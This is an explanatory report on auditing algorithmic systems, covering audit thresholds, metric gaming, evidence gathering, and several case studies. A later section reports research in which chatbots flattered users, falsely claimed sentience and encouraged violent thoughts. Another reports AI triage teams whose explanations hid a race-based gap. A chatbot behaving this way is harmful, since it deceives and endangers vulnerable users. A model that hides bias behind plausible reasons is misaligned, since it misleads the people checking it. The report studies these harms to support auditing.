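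The second auditor keeps that criterion and adds four more. She sets all the thresholds before seeing any results and requires the program to meet every one.

| Harm | Measure | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group loses access to jobs | Lowest impact ratio | At least 0.8 | 0.88 | Pass |
| Capable people lose jobs to an arbitrary score | How much more often people above the cut-off do the job well than people below it | At least 10 percentage points | 2 points | Fail |
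| The same people lose every job | Share rejected by all four employers they applied to, compared with chance | At most 2 times | 3.5 times | Fail |
| Disabled people cannot apply | Share of requests for another format met before applications close | At least 95% | 97% | Not enough information |
| A mistake costs someone a job | Share of reported mistakes corrected within five working days | At least 90% | 30% | Fail |

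To test validity, the auditor needs to know how well people below the cut-off would have done the job, but employers normally never hire them. In this example, the employers first ran the program for a trial period and hired 1,600 people without looking at their scores. Six months later, supervisors rated the work of 568 of the 800 people above the cut-off as satisfactory (71%), and 552 of the 800 below it (69%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the program missed the 10-point threshold. The threshold comes from a short telephone test the employers used before, which had separated good workers from bad ones by 10 points. Supervisors can be wrong or prejudiced too, so the auditor should also check the result against another measure, such as how many callers' problems each worker solved.

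For repeated rejection, she uses the vendor's records to find 2,000 people who each applied to exactly four of the employers. Each employer rejects half of its applicants, so if the decisions were independent, about 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of these people, or 125, would be rejected by all four. In fact 440 were, or 22%. This exceeds the threshold, which is set at twice the chance rate to allow for people who are unsuited to any of the jobs. The vendor would probably argue that unsuitability explains the rejections above the threshold too, and critics could say the same of the similar pattern at pymetrics. The validity result weakens that argument here, because people below the cut-off did the job nearly as well as those above it.

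She doesn't use an impact ratio for disability, because few applicants may disclose a disability and a program that works well for deaf people may be unusable for blind people. She samples 60 of the several hundred requests for another format and finds that 58 were met in time. That is 97%, but with so small a sample the rate for all the requests could plausibly be from 89% to 99%, so she needs to check more of them before she can say whether the vendor meets the 95% threshold. She also needs to find people who gave up without asking, for instance by having disabled testers try to apply.

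The last criterion concerns mistakes such as reading two overlapping jobs as a gap in employment. The employers usually fill a vacancy within a week, so a later correction comes too late. In a sample of 40 reported mistakes, the vendor corrected 12 in time. The impact ratio does not help the other 28 people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that such metrics describe a whole population and cannot explain a single decision.

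If the second auditor had averaged the five results, a better impact ratio could have offset slow corrections, even though the people harmed by the delays would not be the ones who benefited. With separate verdicts, the vendor also knows what to do. It could hire staff to correct mistakes within weeks, but the employers have no good reason to keep rejecting people on a score that barely predicts their work.

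The first audit was correct about what it tested. It was also much cheaper, and customers can compare its result with another vendor's. The second needed records from a dozen employers, months of job ratings and four thresholds that the vendor can dispute.

### Where a threshold comes from

An auditor can take a threshold from convention, as both auditors did with 0.8. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb and not a law, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) argues that machine-learning researchers put too much emphasis on it. Conventions in other industries can be hard to discover. American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the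 first empirical account of how they do it, came out only this year.

It is better to derive the threshold from the harm or from a realistic alternative. The five-day limit comes from how quickly the employers fill vacancies, and the 10-point limit comes from the test that the program replaced. The other two added thresholds are harder to defend. A critic could reasonably ask why the auditor allowed twice the chance rate of repeated rejection and not 1.5 times. She can answer by reporting how far she could move the threshold before the verdict changed. The program would fail at 1.5, 2 or 3 times the chance rate, so choosing among them doesn't change the verdict. The vendor would have passed the access criterion, however, if she had required 85%.

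Auditors also need to distinguish a difference they can detect from one that is too large. With half a million applicants in each of two groups, a gap of 0.3 percentage points in selection rates would be statistically significant, though hardly anyone would object to it. A draft Colorado regulation for life insurers, described by MIT Sloan Management Review, therefore required a gap in approval rates to be both statistically significant (p < 0.05) and larger than 5 percentage points before it counted.

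*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) allows three verdicts to account for uncertainty, an approach the second auditor borrowed. A system passes if the whole confidence interval is within the acceptable range and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the auditor reports that she doesn't have enough information. Someone then has to decide whether employers can keep using the program in the meantime. Letting them continue exposes applicants to a program that may be harmful, while making them stop means the vendor loses out because data is missing.

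How much evidence an auditor should require depends on what will happen as a result of the finding. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for one. Wrongly declaring a violation can have serious consequences, so an auditor should certify one only on strong evidence. In screening, a bad result only leads to a closer look, so the auditor can accept more false alarms.

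A fairness threshold set for one population can wrongly flag fair systems in another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated cities where each system was known to be fair or unfair. Even a fair system shows some disparity by chance, and how much depends on where people live. The audit wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems when it used a threshold from another population. With a threshold calibrated on the population being audited, it flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. The paper concludes that regulators should standardise the procedure for setting the threshold rather than the threshold itself.

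Local calibration reduced the share of unfair systems that the audit detected from 27.4% to 22.4%, so even the recommended version missed more than three-quarters of them. A pass in such a test is weak evidence that a system is fair, and the auditor should publish the detection rate with the verdict.

If nobody knows what a company can achieve, the threshold can start lenient and tighten later. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides published by a California Assembly committee, describes a settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements. The settlement set targets for how closely the people who saw an advertisement had to match, by race and sex, the people eligible to see it. The targets tightened over time, and an independent monitor checked the results.

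### How companies can game a target

Once a vendor knows the criteria, it can improve its results without reducing the harm. The easiest way to raise the impact ratio in the example is to lower the cut-off until nearly everyone passes. If the program selected 98% of one group and 94% of the other, the ratio would be 0.96, but recruiters would then make most of the rejections, and the auditor hasn't tested those decisions. Lam and colleagues' requirement to justify the cut-off and disclose every setting is a partial defence. An auditor can also ask which settings customers use and calculate the ratio for those.

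Vendors can also game time limits. A vendor that must correct 90% of reported mistakes in five days could mark complaints as resolved without reading them, or hide the complaint form so that only a few simple cases arrive. The auditor can add measures that would get worse if the vendor cheated. For example, she could have someone else review a sample of closed complaints, and track the number of complaints per 1,000 applicants.

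The vendor could also bring repeated rejection down to the chance rate by adding random numbers to each score. In most audits, this would fail the validity criterion, because random scores predict nothing. But this program's scores already predict almost nothing, so randomizing them would probably reduce the harm by spreading rejections more fairly, and the employers would lose little.

Companies can also shop for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Lam and colleagues warn that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win customers. An auditor who adopts stricter rules than the law requires may lose business. Published criteria make lenient audits easier to notice, but they also help companies work out how to pass. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this second risk but don't consider it an immediate concern.

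Jafta and colleagues and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* both recommend that auditors set their criteria before they examine the outcomes. Otherwise, an auditor who has seen that the program rejects people everywhere at 3.5 times the chance rate could set the limit at 4 and pass the program. The regulator could require auditors to file their criteria with it first, so that outsiders can check whether the criteria changed.

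### When to require a procedure instead of a number

A percentage threshold works poorly when there are few cases. Suppose a small employer receives six requests a year for an alternative application format. If it misses one, it has met 83% of them, and it can reach a 95% threshold only by meeting all six. The auditor would learn more by checking whether the employer tested the alternative format with disabled people before using it, whether a named person handles requests, and what that person did after the missed request.

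Procedural criteria also suit protections that everyone should have. An audit can require that every rejected applicant be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the decision, and the auditor can fail the employer if she finds a single category of applicants without that option. Requiring only that at least 95% of rejected applicants can appeal would be strange, because it would let the employer deny an appeal to one person in 20. The auditor still needs a number to check that appeals work.

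A number can also trigger a review, as in Lam and colleagues' criteria and O'Neil's loop. The company must explain a ratio below 0.8 or a large gap, and the auditor or regulator judges the explanation. This avoids condemning a system because of one unusual figure. But a company can nearly always offer some explanation, so the approach depends on a judge who is willing to reject one, and an auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to accept it.

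Detailed procedural criteria can reduce auditing to ticking boxes, which Lam and colleagues worry will happen if legal requirements are too restrictive. O'Neil and ORCAA go further and maintain that no universal checklist is possible because too much depends on context. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), O'Neil also discusses how audits can create a false sense of security. Rejecting a universal checklist is hard to reconcile with Lam and colleagues' wish for standard criteria that let people compare audits. One compromise would be to standardise the questions for each type of system, such as whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, and require auditors to justify the thresholds they use in each case.

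## Gathering evidence of harm in a deployed system

Even thorough testing of a hiring program can reveal only hazards, such as a tendency to misread gaps in employment, and not whether the program has hurt anyone. To show harm, an auditor needs evidence of how employers use the program and what happens to applicants. Rismani and colleagues found that this step was missing from research on measures. Several kinds of evidence can help, and each depends on someone's cooperation.

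| Evidence | What it can establish | Access needed | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled queries | How the system responds when one input changes | A way to submit test cases | The developer or deployer |
| Logs and appeals records | What the system did to real people, and which errors somebody corrected | The deployer's records | The deployer, unless a law or court compels it |
| Donated data | What happened to the people who volunteered | Those people's own records | Each person; a company can also make records hard to obtain |
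| Interviews | How people use the output and how it affects them | Willing staff and affected people | Each person; an employer can forbid staff to talk |
| Comparisons with and without the system | Whether the system changed people's outcomes | Outcome records for similar people in both situations | Whoever holds the records or controls the rollout |

### Test queries and official records

In a controlled query, the auditor submits inputs she chooses and observes the outputs. If she submits many résumés twice, with and without a gap in employment, any consistent difference in the scores comes from the gap. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least this kind of access. Training data alone is weaker evidence, because developers can use the same data to train models that behave very differently. Queries also let the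 company keep its code secret, which addresses a common objection to audits. But the auditor must check that the company hasn't given her a less harmful version than the one its customers use.

Auditors can't learn from queries alone why a system behaves as it does or what its developers knew. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in ranking posts. Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who could read the ranking formula might have questioned it earlier.

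Logs record what a system did to people. In 2022, after two campaign groups went to court to get evidence, a court ordered technical examinations of the face-recognition system that Buenos Aires used to look for fugitives. The law restricted the system to people on the fugitive list, but the examiners found that operators had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on it, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). The system was ruled unconstitutional.

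Appeals records prove that particular errors happened, but they undercount errors. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to 5,000 people, 400 of them appeal and 300 win. The records don't cover the 4,600 people who didn't appeal. If an auditor draws 100 of those cases at random and finds ten wrongful stops, her best estimate is 460 wrongful stops among the people who didn't appeal, compared with the 300 found through appeals.

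### Data that people obtain themselves

People can sometimes get the evidence without the company's consent. Data-protection law in Britain and the EU lets individuals request the data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for gig workers, and analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain between 2016 and 2024.

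Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Drivers can't see what the passenger pays, and Uber bars them from asking, so no driver could work out the company's share of a trip. In the year after the change, Uber's median share rose, and it reached 50% on some trips. Most drivers earned less per hour worked, and they spent more unpaid time waiting for jobs. Uber had earlier said that its average share had been stable for many years.

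Donated data is more realistic than data from simulated users, as Diakopoulos notes, but drivers who felt worse off may have been more likely to take part. The fares and pay came from Uber's own systems, so a driver's resentment could not have altered them. It is harder to be sure that the new pricing caused the fall in pay, because demand for rides and the number of drivers may also have changed in 2023. Comparing these drivers with similar ones still on the old pricing would have given stronger evidence.

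The researchers also talked to drivers about what to measure. In a session with 15 of them, one pointed out that Uber counts working time only from accepting a job until dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal had also counted time spent waiting for a job, so the researchers calculated hourly pay both ways. Interviews can uncover a harm that nobody has thought to measure, but a sample of 15 is too small to show how common it is.

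### Whether Wisconsin's dropout warnings helped

To find out whether a system changes people's lives, an auditor has to compare their outcomes with what would have happened without it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) came close to making this comparison for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The system estimated each student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the risk low, moderate or high. The state advised schools to help high-risk students first. The state also gave the researchers records of about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade, at about 13 or 14.

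The scores sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk. But accurate scores help students only if schools use them well. These graduation rates can't show whether schools helped, because the students labelled high risk were already more likely to drop out.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to a student's estimated chance of graduating, and labelled the student high risk if the total was below 0.785. A student with an estimate of 0.754 was labelled high risk (0.784), while one with 0.756 was labelled moderate risk (0.786). Such students are practically alike except for the label, so if graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label probably caused the jump. The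 researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side, using the 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the lines at that point.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6 points. The label may therefore have helped more than one in ten students near the cut-off to graduate on time, or it may have had no effect. The estimate applies only to this group and doesn't show how the label affected students at greatest risk, or what would have happened if Wisconsin had issued no warnings.

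Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014, in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

The result of a bias audit of the Wisconsin scores would have depended on whether the auditor compared accuracy or rankings. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, but they were more accurate for non-white students than for white ones, so an auditor who compared accuracy would have found no disadvantage to non-white students. The rankings did put them at a disadvantage. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students close to 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white students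 first. The state could have corrected this by adjusting the scores. But if the label did nothing for the students who received it, giving it to more non-white students would not have helped them graduate.

A bias audit would also not have tested whether schools needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a student's school and district predicted dropout almost as well as individual scores did, and that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that choosing students by school and district would have done as much good, provided that the help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. They caution that this may not hold in places very different from Wisconsin, such as New York City.

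### Testing a team of models

An auditor also has to decide whether to test a single model or the whole system that produces the decision. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) built teams of AI models that rated how urgently emergency patients needed care. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first rated the patient independently, then read some of the others' answers over two rounds of debate, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. They tested five models with four patterns of communication, for a total of 20 teams.

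Each of the 20 teams rated 120 real cases from emergency-department records, in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Every team, on average, rated the Black version as more urgent than the white one. The gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. A gap of 0.05 would result if 5 in every 100 Black patients were rated one level more urgent. But the direction was consistent across 60 runs. The Black version got the more urgent average rating in 57, and the other three showed no gap.

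These teams could pass several common checks. Their accuracy, measured against the urgency levels in the hospital records, was almost the same for both races. Each decision also looked reasonable on its own. When the researchers had some teams write out their reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed by race mentioned race. Removing every mention of race before the final step barely changed the gap, because the models' ratings already reflected it. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering". An auditor can expose it by running the whole system on both versions of a patient and comparing the final decisions.

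The paper gives weaker evidence that fair models can form an unfair team. The individual models already rated Black patients as more urgent, and debate did not cancel out this gap. An auditor who changed the patient's race when testing a single model would have caught it. One gap emerged only during debate. Models in teams that communicated through a central hub began to favour men for medical imaging, which they had not done alone. That gap disappeared before the final decision, so it would not have changed any patient's care.

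All of these gaps are hazards, since the researchers built the teams for the experiment and no hospital used them. In a real emergency department, a nurse might overrule the rating, and the effect on other patients would depend on how many were waiting. An auditor would need data on waiting times and medical outcomes to find out whether anyone was worse off.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

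An auditor of a personalised chatbot may have to examine conversations that last for months, because the chatbot adapts to its user. Auditors often test chatbots without any history. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such tests miss harms that emerge through use, and that comparing demographic groups hides disagreements within them. For example, a user might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from her own culture but later feel that it is stereotyping her, while another user from the same culture might never mind.

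Cha proposes auditing individual interactions with a chatbot. Users could mark the moment when a response felt harmful and, if they wished, explain why. They could also read how people with similar experiences had described a harm, and adopt, change or reject that description. Their feedback would shape the chatbot's later answers instead of only going into a report for the developer. Taking part would be voluntary, because people from minorities might otherwise have to do most of the work of correcting the system and disclose the most about themselves.

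Cha offers no experiment, and acknowledges that harm is hard to measure when users disagree about it. An auditor could still check what the company does with the feedback, for example by using test accounts to mark responses as harmful and seeing whether the behaviour stops. A bigger limitation is that the proposal covers only harms that users recognise. If a chatbot has gradually persuaded someone of a delusion, she is unlikely to mark its messages as harmful, because she believes them.

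Complete conversations can reveal what such a user doesn't notice at the time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used an AI model to label the messages, and its labels matched theirs nearly as well as theirs matched each other's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations also tended to last much longer after a message expressing romantic interest.

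These logs can't show how common such harm is, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The cause is also uncertain. Romantic messages might have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot might have sent more of them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on a larger collection of 185 reports, but some are secondhand. To estimate how often the harm occurs, an auditor would need a random sample of users' conversations. The company holds those conversations, and users may reasonably not want a stranger to read them.

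### Few published audits in the Global South

Many deployed systems have never had a published audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, and counted fewer than twenty published over the past decade, although Latin American public bodies alone have 234 documented algorithms. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and stands to gain if funders require more of them, as the paper recommends. Even if they missed half of the published audits, the total would still be fewer than forty.

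Lack of access explains some of the shortage. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it, so it published its methods and findings on human rights instead. Some completed audits remain unpublished. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American country's child-welfare system, but the institutions that commissioned it never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard now describe its findings without naming the country.

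The system scored 3.9 million children. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family. The developers had chosen this target because the model could predict it best. Children the authorities had never noticed, often the most vulnerable, were therefore likely to get low scores. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included no one that age.

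### How a rare event can make a model look reliable

The child-welfare model's headline score was 0.94 out of 1. The score is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen child who entered the separation programme as higher risk than a randomly chosen child who didn't. A score this high can be misleading here because only about 3 in 1,000 children entered the programme.

The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest scores and detected 73% of those who entered. The table applies these figures to 100,000 children, and then the same error rates to an imaginary population in which one child in ten enters.

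| Out of 100,000 children | 3 in 1,000 enter | 100 in 1,000 enter |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the programme | 300 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 219 | 7,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,781 | 4,316 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.4% | 63% |

In the real system, only about one flag in 23 would be correct, and the model would miss 81 of the 300 children. The score of 0.94 can't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common the event is and would be the same in both columns, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the event's rarity inflates it.

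Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The model classifies 95.1% of the 100,000 children correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.7% correctly. The auditor also needs records of what was done after each flag, because a wrongly flagged family might welcome an offer of tutoring but dread a visit from an investigator.

### Cost, delay and attribution

Following people's lives takes much longer than running test queries. Binns and colleagues worked with drivers and organisers for two years. Wisconsin's students were due to graduate more than four years after they received their eighth-grade scores, and the evaluation appeared in 2023, the year the system ended. The result was still inconclusive. If the estimate had stayed at 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed about twice as many students near the cut-off to rule out zero, and might have had to wait several more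 years for them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that their audits were inexpensive and used small teams and reusable methods. But those audits mostly relied on existing data and documents, which costs far less than tracking people for years. An auditor can look for earlier signs of benefit or harm, although these may be misleading. In the 2014 school trial, for example, attendance improved slightly but grades did not.

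Even a clear change in people's lives can have several causes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin never systematically recorded what schools did in response to the warnings. If the warnings had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools ignored them or offered help that didn't work.

Responsibility may also be split among several organisations. Eticas assessed a service that gives AI-generated advice to farmers in Kenya and India. Different organisations supply its data, models and services. If a farmer follows bad advice and loses a crop, each supplier can blame another. To trace the mistake, an auditor would need logs from every supplier, and any of them could refuse to share theirs.

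When the evidence is uncertain, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume a system complies, its owner gains by disclosing as little as possible. If auditors presume it doesn't comply, the owner has a reason to supply evidence. With Wisconsin's interval of −2 to 11.6 points, the state could not show that its warnings helped students and a critic could not show that they didn't, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.
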